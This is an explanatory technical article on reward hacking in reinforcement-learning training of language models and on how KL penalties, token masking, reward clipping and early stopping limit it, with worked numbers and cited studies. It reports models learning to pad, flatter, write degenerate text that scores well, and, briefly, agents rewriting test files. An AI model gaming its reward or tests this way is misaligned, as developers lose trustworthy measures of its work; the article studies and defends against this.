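# KL penalties, token masking, reward clipping and early stopping against reward hacking in language models

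## How training on a score produces text that exploits it

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system, trained to raise a score, raises it in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. Language models are prone to it in the later part of their training. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this further training into three stages: imitation of example answers, tuning towards human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

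In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, a scorer gives it a number, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. That number, the proxy reward, stands in for the true reward, which is the quality the developers actually want and is usually too slow or too expensive to measure at every step. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Later the proxy reward can rise without the true reward, and the model may end up producing repetitive, padded or incoherent text that scores very well. Penalties on divergence from the original model, limits on the words the model may use, caps on the reward, and early stopping are simple ways to limit the damage.

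### Text generation as a decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and appending it to the text gives the next state. The episode ends when the model emits an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The model is the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action.

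The action space is the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 32,000 for Google's T5. Most reinforcement learning algorithms for discrete choices were developed on problems with far fewer options. With 50,000 choices per step, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Any scorer has been trained or tested on only a tiny fraction of these, so optimizing for high scores can produce text for which the scores mean very little.

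The reward is usually a single number for the whole response, given only at the end. The algorithm must then determine which of perhaps several hundred token choices contributed to it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) handles this with a second network, the value function. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for robot control and video games. When PPO trains a language model, the policy generates a batch of responses, and the value function estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the text. The advantage is the actual outcome minus this estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

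PPO also limits how far a single update can go, using ratio clipping. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it, in a response that scored better than expected. With a clipping range of 0.2, the update gains nothing by raising that probability above 0.12. If the response scored worse than expected, the update gains nothing by lowering it below 0.08. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result.

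However, ratio clipping compares the policy only with its own latest version, so many small steps can still move it far from the starting model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that under PPO, divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing else limited it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, has no value function. The policy answers each question many times (64 in that work), and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response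 receives the same advantage, and GRPO, like PPO, has no information about why the response scored well. Removing the value network saves a good deal of memory, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shift in recent work from PPO towards methods of this kind.

### Where the reward comes from

The simplest rewards for text are overlap metrics. ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. A classifier's score can also serve as the reward. For example, a network trained to recognise positive film reviews can be used to train a model to write them.

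For open-ended tasks, developers more often train a reward model on human comparisons. People pick the better of two responses, and the reward model learns to assign scores that predict their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores, so a response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. A second language model can also replace the human raters. For mathematics and programming, rule-based checks can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests.

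*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes human ratings, model judges and rule-based checks as lossy compressions of what people want. Human raters often mistake length for thoroughness, so a reward model trained on their choices scores longer answers higher, and the policy learns to pad. A policy trained on a model judge's scores inherits the judge's blind spots. A rule-based check covers the answer but not how the model arrived at it, and an agent with access to the test files may rewrite the tests.

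### An early case: summaries trained for ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) reported an early example in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a small recurrent network, a design that predates today's language models, to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles. One version learned only to predict the words of human-written summaries. Two others started from its parameters and continued with reinforcement learning, one on ROUGE-L alone and the other on a weighted mix of ROUGE-L and word prediction. For 100 test articles, five crowdworkers then rated every summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which system had written it.

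| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained on ROUGE-L alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but people rated it worst. Its summary of an article on the racing driver Jenson Button scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the word-prediction version. The summary began with two sensible sentences, followed by "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The rest was little more than stray words between full stops. Fragments like these can still match words in the reference summary, and ROUGE doesn't measure grammar.

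At test time, Paulus and colleagues blocked outright repetition as an exploit by setting to zero the probability of any token that would complete a three-word sequence already in the summary. The text still degenerated, mostly into short and truncated sentences near the end. When they used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, it degenerated differently, with summaries nearly always running to the maximum length and often breaking off abruptly.

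Training on the mixed objective produced a ROUGE-1 score 1.29 points lower than training on ROUGE-L alone, but people rated its summaries highest on both scales. The word-prediction term kept the network's output closer to ordinary prose, which is also the idea behind a KL penalty.

### Reward hacking, overoptimization and degenerate text

Formal definitions of reward hacking disagree about how bad the outcome must be to count. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if any policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, a household wants its attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values the three equally, but rewards its robot only for the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although it does less of what the household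 wants.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when the trained policy has a lower true reward than the base policy it is compared with. Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-only summarizer meets this definition, since people rated it below its starting point on both scales. But the definition excludes a policy that improves a great deal and then loses half the gain to padding. A looser working definition that also covers this case is raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or leave it unchanged.

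Overoptimization is the part of a training run after the true reward has peaked, when it declines while the proxy reward continues to rise. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model has become better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy was never quite the right target. Reward hacking can begin well before the peak, since a model may add both padding and useful content in the same update while the true reward still rises on balance.

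The most visible result is degenerate text, which is repetitive, formulaic, copied or incoherent but still scores well. Plenty of reward hacking produces fluent text instead, such as well-written flattery or a fabricated derivation that reads as well as a sound one. A restraint that keeps the policy close to normal text may not prevent these exploits, because they may already be close to it.

### Measuring distance: KL divergence

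Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model at the start of training. For a single token choice the definition is

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(token) × ln( policy(token) / reference(token) ),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the policy's own probabilities as weights. Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats.

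Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a reward that favours enthusiasm:

| Token | Reference | Policy | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 × ln(0.357) = −0.257 |
| fine | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 × ln(1) = 0 |
| superb | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 × ln(10) = 1.151 |

The total is 0.894 nats. Nearly all of it comes from "superb", a token that is unlikely under the reference model but that the policy now produces half the time. KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, so weighting by the reference probabilities instead gives 0.606. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and infinite if the policy can produce a token that has zero probability under the reference model.

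The divergences at each token add up over a full response, so an average of 0.1 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 100 tokens. For comparison, best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and a scorer keeps the best, diverges from the original model by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. That is about 6 nats when n is 1,000 and about 10 when n is 60,000.

KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, not whether the change is harmful. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They also found that PPO reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for comparable gains, so KL is a poor measure for comparing training methods.

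### Measuring the damage

Perplexity is a check on fluency that takes little compute. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a separate language model assigns to each token of the output. A perplexity of 32 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 32 equally likely tokens. Garbled text has high perplexity, but a phrase repeated many times can have very low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

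The loops lower the ratio of distinct n-grams (word sequences of length n) to total n-grams, so this ratio can be used to detect them. "Very good very good very good" contains five word pairs but only two distinct ones, for a ratio of 0.4. Random words would score high on this measure despite being meaningless.

Human ratings come closer to what developers want, but they are costly and noisy. When Ramamurthy and colleagues asked three people at a time to choose between two short generated sentences, agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Raters also notice things that metrics don't capture. Across five tasks, models with PPO added after supervised training scored higher on automatic metrics than models with supervised training alone, but people preferred the supervised-only models on two of them. Ramamurthy and colleagues read this as a possible sign of undetected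 reward hacking.

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to some fixed alternative. The judge is now often another language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for instance, used GPT-4's preferences between model outputs and human-written answers as a stand-in for true quality. Such judges have biases, and a policy can drift towards those they share with the proxy reward. Some experiments instead define the true reward as the score from a larger "gold" reward model. This makes thousands of measurements practical, but it doesn't show how well the gold model matches human preferences.

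When answers can be marked right or wrong, held-out tests are the strongest evidence, particularly if they include skills outside the training tasks. They don't measure whether the text around the answer is readable or honest.

The ROUGE-only summarizer shows why evaluators need several of these measures at once. Its relevance rating fell by 0.82 points and its readability rating by 2.58, so raters asked only about relevance would have missed most of the problem. Counting distinct three-word sequences would not have revealed it either, because the decoder could not repeat any such sequence.

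### Four restraints

A KL penalty lowers the training objective in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Token masking prevents the policy from sampling some tokens, typically the unlikely ones, by setting their probability to zero during training. Reward clipping caps the proxy reward at a fixed value, so responses gain nothing by scoring above it. Early stopping ends the run before the true reward falls, or goes back to a copy of the model saved before it fell.

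## How the four restraints work

### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL coefficient, β, sets how much extra reward the policy needs to offset each nat of divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this objective to train GPT-2 on human comparisons, with the proxy reward rescaled so that the starting model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On that scale, with a β of 0.1, a policy that has drifted by 10 nats must score one standard deviation above the starting model's average to offset the penalty.

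In that work, the KL penalty encouraged varied output and kept the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were valid. In the style tasks, such as continuing a book excerpt with positive sentiment, the human labelers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses that the policy samples. They run the reference model on the same text and compare the two models' log-probabilities token by token. The reward for each token is then

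−β × [ln policy(token) − ln reference(token)],

and the last token also receives the proxy reward for the whole response. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, write the reward this way.

In the earlier three-token vocabulary, with β at 0.1, the policy gives "superb" a probability of 0.50 and the reference model gives it 0.05. The log-ratio is 2.30, so the KL penalty subtracts 0.23 from the reward each time the policy generates the word. The policy gives "good" a lower probability than the reference model does (0.25 against 0.70), so generating that word adds 0.10 to the reward. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, the penalty is 0.089, which is β times the KL divergence of 0.894 nats.

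The order of the two logarithms matters. Ramamurthy and colleagues, in the paper that introduced NLPO, print the difference as log reference minus log policy and then subtract it from the reward. Taken literally, that formula would reward the policy for drifting. It is presumably a misprint, since tighter KL targets kept the text closer to the starting model in their experiments. The sample code for the measurement in Lambert's *Lecture 10* uses the usual order, policy minus reference.

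A KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy diverges from the reference model, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can diverge. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's weight, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A response with an extremely high reward can therefore still dominate.

### Steering beta towards a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

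error = (measured KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + K × error)

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" adjusts β, the weight on the KL penalty, after measuring how far the KL is from its target. The error is that gap divided by the target, clipped to between -0.2 and 0.2, and β changes by a fraction K of the error, with K set to 0.1. With a target of 8 nats and a measured KL of 8.8, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. When the KL is below the target, β falls and the policy can move more freely.

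β can grow by at most 2% per adjustment, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. Ramamurthy and colleagues generally used a K of 0.2, which reduces this to about 18. A policy that changes quickly can overshoot the KL target well before β is large enough to restrain it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive KL controller and a starting β of 0.05, in which the reward began to fall partway through. The paper's explanation is that the policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher score at a much larger divergence. Both scores came from the reward model used in training, so the comparison doesn't show which policy wrote better text.

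According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, or dropped the KL term in many recipes for training reasoning. Some libraries still offer the controller, including PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, which documents it as *AdaptiveKLController*.

### In the reward or in the loss

A program can apply the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the program treats the log-ratio as a constant that lowers a response's advantage, and the update then makes that response less likely. In the loss, the penalty is a separate term that the program differentiates directly with respect to the network's parameters. PPO for language models usually applies the penalty in the reward, and GRPO made the loss version popular.

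GRPO also uses a different estimate of the divergence. The plain log-ratio goes by the name K1. GRPO's estimate, K3, is

reference/policy − 1 − ln(reference/policy).

K3 is 1.40 for "superb" and 0.77 for "good", compared with 2.30 and −1.03 for K1. K3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample than K1, but both average 0.894 nats over the policy's choices.

An estimate of the KL penalty can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. The policy's parameters affect both the log-ratio of a sampled token and the chance of sampling that token, so a program that differentiates only the log-ratio misses the second effect. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators*, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with each.

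| Estimate | Place | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No (it averages to zero) | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss, as in GRPO | No | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, raising β only adds noise and does not pull the policy towards the reference model. Shah and colleagues tried four values of β from 0.05 to 1, and the Llama model was unstable at every value except 0.1. K1 in the reward, the only combination with the correct gradient, produced models that did better on both the training subject and other subjects.

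GRPO's version was stable, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives that K3 in the loss follows the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. This weakens the penalty on the tokens that a reward hack is likely to need. In the three-token example, the intended penalty pushes down the network's raw score for "superb" with a strength of 0.70, and GRPO's version with a strength of 0.45. If the reference probability of "superb" were one in a million, with "fine" taking up the difference, the intended push would rise to about 3.4, but GRPO's only to 0.50.

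Another discrepancy arises when GRPO makes several updates on one batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly older policy, so a correct average would weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO omits this weight from its KL term, so its gradient does not in general match the intended objective. Two systems that report the same β may therefore restrain their policies by quite different amounts.

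### How ratio clipping differs

He, Qu and colleagues write in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that a KL penalty towards the starting model is usually used to counter reward hacking, and ratio clipping towards the current policy to keep updates stable.

Clipped updates can add up quickly. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.001, and every update raises it by 20%, the most that a clipping range of 0.2 rewards. After 35 updates, its probability has passed 0.5, although no single update broke the limit. Under a KL penalty, the policy would by then be penalized by more than 6 nats, times β, each time it used the token.

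Schulman and colleagues also tested a "KL penalty" in the original PPO paper, but theirs was based on divergence from the policy just before the update, not from a fixed starting model. One version halved β when the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5 and doubled it when the divergence exceeded 1.5 times the target. On the simulated robot tasks, policies trained with these penalties scored between 0.62 and 0.74, below the best result with ratio clipping. These results concern stable learning and are not evidence about whether a penalty towards a fixed reference model prevents reward hacking.

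Lambert reports that recent recipes for training models on long tasks with tools have been dropping the reference penalty. Their designers worry more about the gap between the policy being updated and the policy that sampled the responses. Some of these recipes discard the gradient for tokens where that gap is large. The designers also call this masking, but the model can still produce those tokens, whereas NLPO prevents it from producing the tokens it masks.

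### Reference resets

A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The measured divergence drops to zero, and the penalty then applies to movement away from the new reference.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a long training run for a small reasoning model, explains why resetting the reference model can be useful. As the policy improved, the KL term made up more and more of the loss and the updates shrank, even though the KL coefficient β was only 0.0001. The team reset the reference model and the optimizer state when scores on held-out tasks fell sharply or stopped improving.

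Some tasks require a large move away from the starting model. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes training a model to reason in a new language, with a growing share of the reasoning in that language. When the share becomes large, the method resets the reference model and applies a KL penalty. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed both the reset and the penalty at once, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

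Resets also weaken the tie to the original model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) reset the reference model at fixed intervals. They derived that if each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after i rounds is the same as with a single penalty of β/i towards the original model. Ten rounds with a β of 0.1 would therefore produce the same policy as one long run with a β of 0.01. In practice, none of the weaker fixed penalties they tried matched the resets. They attribute the difference to the path of training, because long training between resets led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

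### Token masking

A KL penalty penalizes the policy for choosing unlikely tokens, whereas a mask makes them impossible to sample. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe et al., 2021) introduced an early form of masking called TrufLL. The aim was to train a network by reinforcement learning alone, with no example sentences for the task. The network was given an image and an answer and had to write a question. It was rewarded if a separate model's reply to the question matched the answer.

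With thousands of words to choose from at each step, an untrained network rarely produces a sentence at all. TrufLL therefore runs a second, fixed language model alongside it and permits only a subset of the vocabulary at each step. Martin and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the subset:

- the k words that the fixed model considers most likely
- every word above a probability threshold
- the top-p set, the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p
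- k random draws from the fixed model

The first always allows the same number of tokens, while the others allow more when the fixed model is uncertain about what comes next.

On synthetic images with an 86-word vocabulary, the network without truncation wrote a question that led to the right answer 17% of the time. Adding a KL penalty towards a fixed language model did not help, with rates between 14% and 17%. Truncation with a probability threshold of 0.05 raised the rate to 48% when the fixed model was trained on related text, and to 56% when it was trained on the task's own questions.

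The truncated networks wrote highly repetitive questions. Martin and colleagues generated ten questions for the same image and answer and measured their overlap on a scale where 1 means identical. The truncated networks scored 0.95, while a network trained on example questions scored 0.44. Restricting a policy to likely words excludes gibberish, but does not stop it from writing the same likely sentence every time.

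### NLPO step by step

NLPO replaces TrufLL's fixed language model with a recent copy of the policy itself. Ramamurthy and colleagues build it on PPO, and it works as follows:

1. Copy the starting policy. The copy is the masking policy.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and begin a response to each. At every token, compute the masking policy's probabilities and find its top-p set.
3. Set the current policy's probability to zero for every token outside that set. Rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and sample the next token from them.
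4. Score the finished responses, subtract the per-token KL penalty and estimate the advantages.
5. Update the policy with PPO's ratio clipping, and update the value function.
6. After every μ updates, replace the masking policy with the current policy.

If p is 1, the mask removes nothing and NLPO is the same as PPO. In the experiments on continuing film reviews, p was 0.9 and μ was 5. Each run had 50 updates, so the masking policy changed about ten times.

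Ramamurthy and colleagues chose a recent copy because it contains more information about the task than the untrained reference model. They acknowledge that the mask removes the wrong tokens if the starting policy isn't already somewhat competent. They also found it critical to sample the same way during training and testing, especially in translation. Otherwise a model could earn high rewards in training and do badly on the test.

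### How far a mask lets the policy drift

Truncation by itself moves a distribution only a little. Let m be the total probability of the top-p set, which is at least p. Rescaling divides the probability of every remaining token by m, so the log-ratio between the truncated and the original distribution is −ln m for each of them. The average is the same number:

KL(truncated ‖ original) = −ln m ≤ −ln p.

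With top-p masking at p = 0.9, the KL divergence from the reference distribution is at most 0.105 nats per token, or about 5 nats over the 48 tokens of a film-review continuation. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are 0.70 for "good", 0.25 for "fine" and 0.05 for "superb". The mask keeps "good" and "fine", which total 0.95, and rescales their probabilities to 0.737 and 0.263. The divergence is then 0.051 nats. A stricter mask can change the text more, up to 0.693 nats per token at p = 0.5.

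This bound covers only truncation. Between refreshes, training can shift probability freely within the permitted set. If the masking policy gives a permitted token a probability of 0.001, the mask does not prevent training from raising that token to near certainty, which is a divergence of 6.9 nats at that one step.

Refreshing the copy then removes any fixed reference point. Suppose the reward had no effect and the policy only learned to match its truncated distribution before each refresh. If every mask kept exactly 90% of the probability, ten refreshes would leave 0.9^10, or 35%, of the original probability. The divergence from the original distribution would be 1.05 nats per token, or about 51 nats over a 48-token response. If each mask keeps a fraction p of the probability, the divergence per token grows by −ln p with each refresh until a single token remains.

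With a reward, the policy can drift further, because it need not stay with the tokens that were likely at the start. If training raises the probability of "fine" from 0.25 to 0.95, the top-p set contains only "fine" at the next refresh, and the policy can no longer write "good", which used to be the most likely word. The mask now preserves whatever habits the policy has acquired, whether good or bad. Only the KL penalty, which NLPO keeps, still limits drift from the original model.

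### Reward clipping

The simplest form of reward clipping is a hard cap:

training reward = min(proxy reward, c).

Fu and colleagues tried capping rewards at 5.0. Under this cap, responses that score 4.0, 5.5 and 9.0 earn 4.0, 5.0 and 5.0, so the training algorithm can't distinguish between responses above the cap. If every response in a GRPO group exceeds the cap, they all have an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

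Reward clipping can give responses that score 5.5 and 9.0 the same reward. This is the intended effect if the higher score comes from an exploit that the other response doesn't use, but the cap also discards any real difference in quality between the two. Clipping doesn't change rewards below the cap, so padding that lifts a response from 3.0 to 5.0 still adds as much reward as it would without clipping.

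To choose the cap c well, developers need to know roughly where high scores stop reflecting quality. Fu and colleagues describe such a threshold in their PPO runs, but finding it requires some measure of true reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, there are no excessively high scores to cap.

Reward models produce scores on arbitrary scales, so many developers normalise the scores before clipping them. They subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation, and clip the result to a range such as −1 to 1. Fu and colleagues tested an equivalent version, up to scale, that clips each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean.

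An upper limit set one standard deviation above the average score moves as the policy's scores change. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the limit is 3. If the average rises to 6 and the standard deviation stays the same, the limit rises to 7. Such a limit protects training from single outliers but, unlike a fixed interval, doesn't cap how far the proxy reward can climb. The documentation for *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, a module in an NVIDIA training library, describes a fixed-interval option that clamps each reward to a chosen interval and then maps it linearly onto another.

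Smooth versions replace the cap with a curve that flattens gradually. The method that Fu and colleagues propose, Preference as Reward, uses the sigmoid function:

training reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the reward model's score for a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the training reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. With several reference responses, the method averages the results.

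| Points above the reference response | Training reward | Gain from the last point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.011 |

The fifth point of reward adds about a twentieth as much as the first. Unlike a hard cap, the curve preserves the order of the responses, but it almost removes the incentive to raise a very good score to a suspiciously high one. With a β of 0.1, a KL penalty would cancel the gain from the fifth point if earning it required more than 0.11 nats of extra divergence.

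Fu and colleagues also have a reason to bound the reward besides preventing exploits. Very large rewards make it harder for PPO's value function to predict future reward, and poor predictions lead to erratic advantages and overly aggressive updates. They compared the sigmoid with related curves, including tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, and a log-sigmoid, which has an upper limit but no lower one.

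GRPO can undo much of this flattening, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. If a group has two responses with training rewards of 0.982 and 0.993, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. A hard cap avoids this problem when both rewards exceed it, because both are then clipped to the same value.

### Early stopping

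Early stopping limits the number of updates, while the other three restraints change what the policy learns from each update. Stopping rules differ mainly in the information they use.

Stopping after a fixed number of steps requires no measurement during the run. Ziegler and colleagues trained for 2 million episodes, and Ramamurthy and colleagues trained their film-review models for 64,000 steps. The number has to be chosen from experience with similar runs, and it stays the same even if one run goes wrong sooner than another.

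A KL budget requires the log-probabilities of the policy and the reference model, which a program with a KL penalty already computes. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20 because, in their experience, higher values went with repetitive reward hacking. Setting the limit requires someone to read the text from earlier runs, and the limit may not transfer to another training method.

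Scores on held-out prompts are a more direct measure of what developers care about, provided that the scorer is independent of the proxy reward. Fu and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, every tenth of an epoch (a full pass through the training prompts). They recorded the proxy reward and the win rate against the starting model, as judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. If the proxy reward rises while the win rate falls, that is a sign to stop training. Fu and colleagues argue that reward shaping makes it easier to stop in time, because the policy stays near its peak for longer.

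It can be hard to keep the measure used for early stopping independent of the reward. In one set of experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano to label the preferences that trained the reward model, then used win rates from the same judge to decide when to stop runs early. If that judge overrates long answers, the reward and the stopping rule have the same flaw. Win rates are also noisy. A win rate near 50%, measured on 100 prompts, has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a small apparent peak may be chance. Developers who select the best of ten checkpoints need fresh prompts to find out how good it is.

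Human checks require labelers throughout the run. Ziegler and colleagues tracked progress by regularly showing labelers two responses from the starting model and two from the current policy, and recording how often they chose one from the policy. When choosing the best of four responses, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

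People can also overlook flaws that the reward model fails to penalize. The summarization models in that work mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The labelers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, possibly because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If their votes had decided when to stop, training would have continued.

### What each restraint limits

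| Restraint | What it restrains | What developers choose | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Distance from the reference model | β or a target KL, and when to reset the reference | Large changes that earn enough reward, and exploits close to normal text |
| Token masking | Reachable tokens at each step | p, and how often to refresh the copy | Repetition of likely tokens, and gradual drift with a refreshed copy |
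| Reward clipping | Size of the incentive | The cap, or the shape and centre of the curve | Exploits that pay off below the cap |
| Early stopping | Duration of training | A stopping rule and its measurements | Exploits that the policy learns before the stop |

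## What theory says the restraints can guarantee

The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty has an exact formula, which can be used to calculate how common an exploit would become if training ran to completion. The same calculation can include a cap on the reward. Theorems about early stopping and about other measures of distance rest on different assumptions, most of which are hard to meet when training a language model.

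### The optimum under a KL penalty

For one prompt, let ref(y) be the reference model's probability of giving the response y, π(y) the policy's probability and r(y) the proxy reward. The training objective is the average, over the policy's responses, of

r(y) − β ln( π(y) / ref(y) ).

Now define a new distribution,

π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/ref(y)) + β ln Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

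β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the same kind and notes that the result was already known.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets π\* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. When β is large, the evidence is weak and the policy stays near the prior.

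Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because variety does not raise expected reward. On this view, developers would want the penalty even with a flawless reward model.

### How common an exploit becomes

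Suppose that all ordinary responses to a prompt have the same score and that exploits score 1 point more. Under π\*, the ratio of exploits to ordinary responses is the reference model's ratio multiplied by exp(1/β). This multiplier is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about 485 million when β is 0.05. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, gives the general rule for any two outputs.

| β | Exploit's advantage | Final share if it starts at one in a million | Final share if it starts at 1% |
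|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 (capped) | 0.015% | 60% |

The KL penalty for switching completely to the exploit explains most of this table. Switching would produce a KL divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the exploit's starting share. That is 13.8 nats for a share of one in a million and 4.6 nats for 1%. With a β of 0.1, the penalties are 1.38 and 0.46. Switching adds 1 to the reward, so it gives a net gain only for the exploit that was already fairly common. Halving β lowers the rarer exploit's penalty to 0.69, and that exploit then takes over too.

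A KL penalty therefore guards well against exploits that the reference model almost never produces, but poorly against those it already produces occasionally, as it might with padding or flattery. Keeping the second exploit's final share at 2% would require a β of about 1.4. At that strength, a genuinely better response with the same starting share and advantage would also rise only from 1% to 2%.

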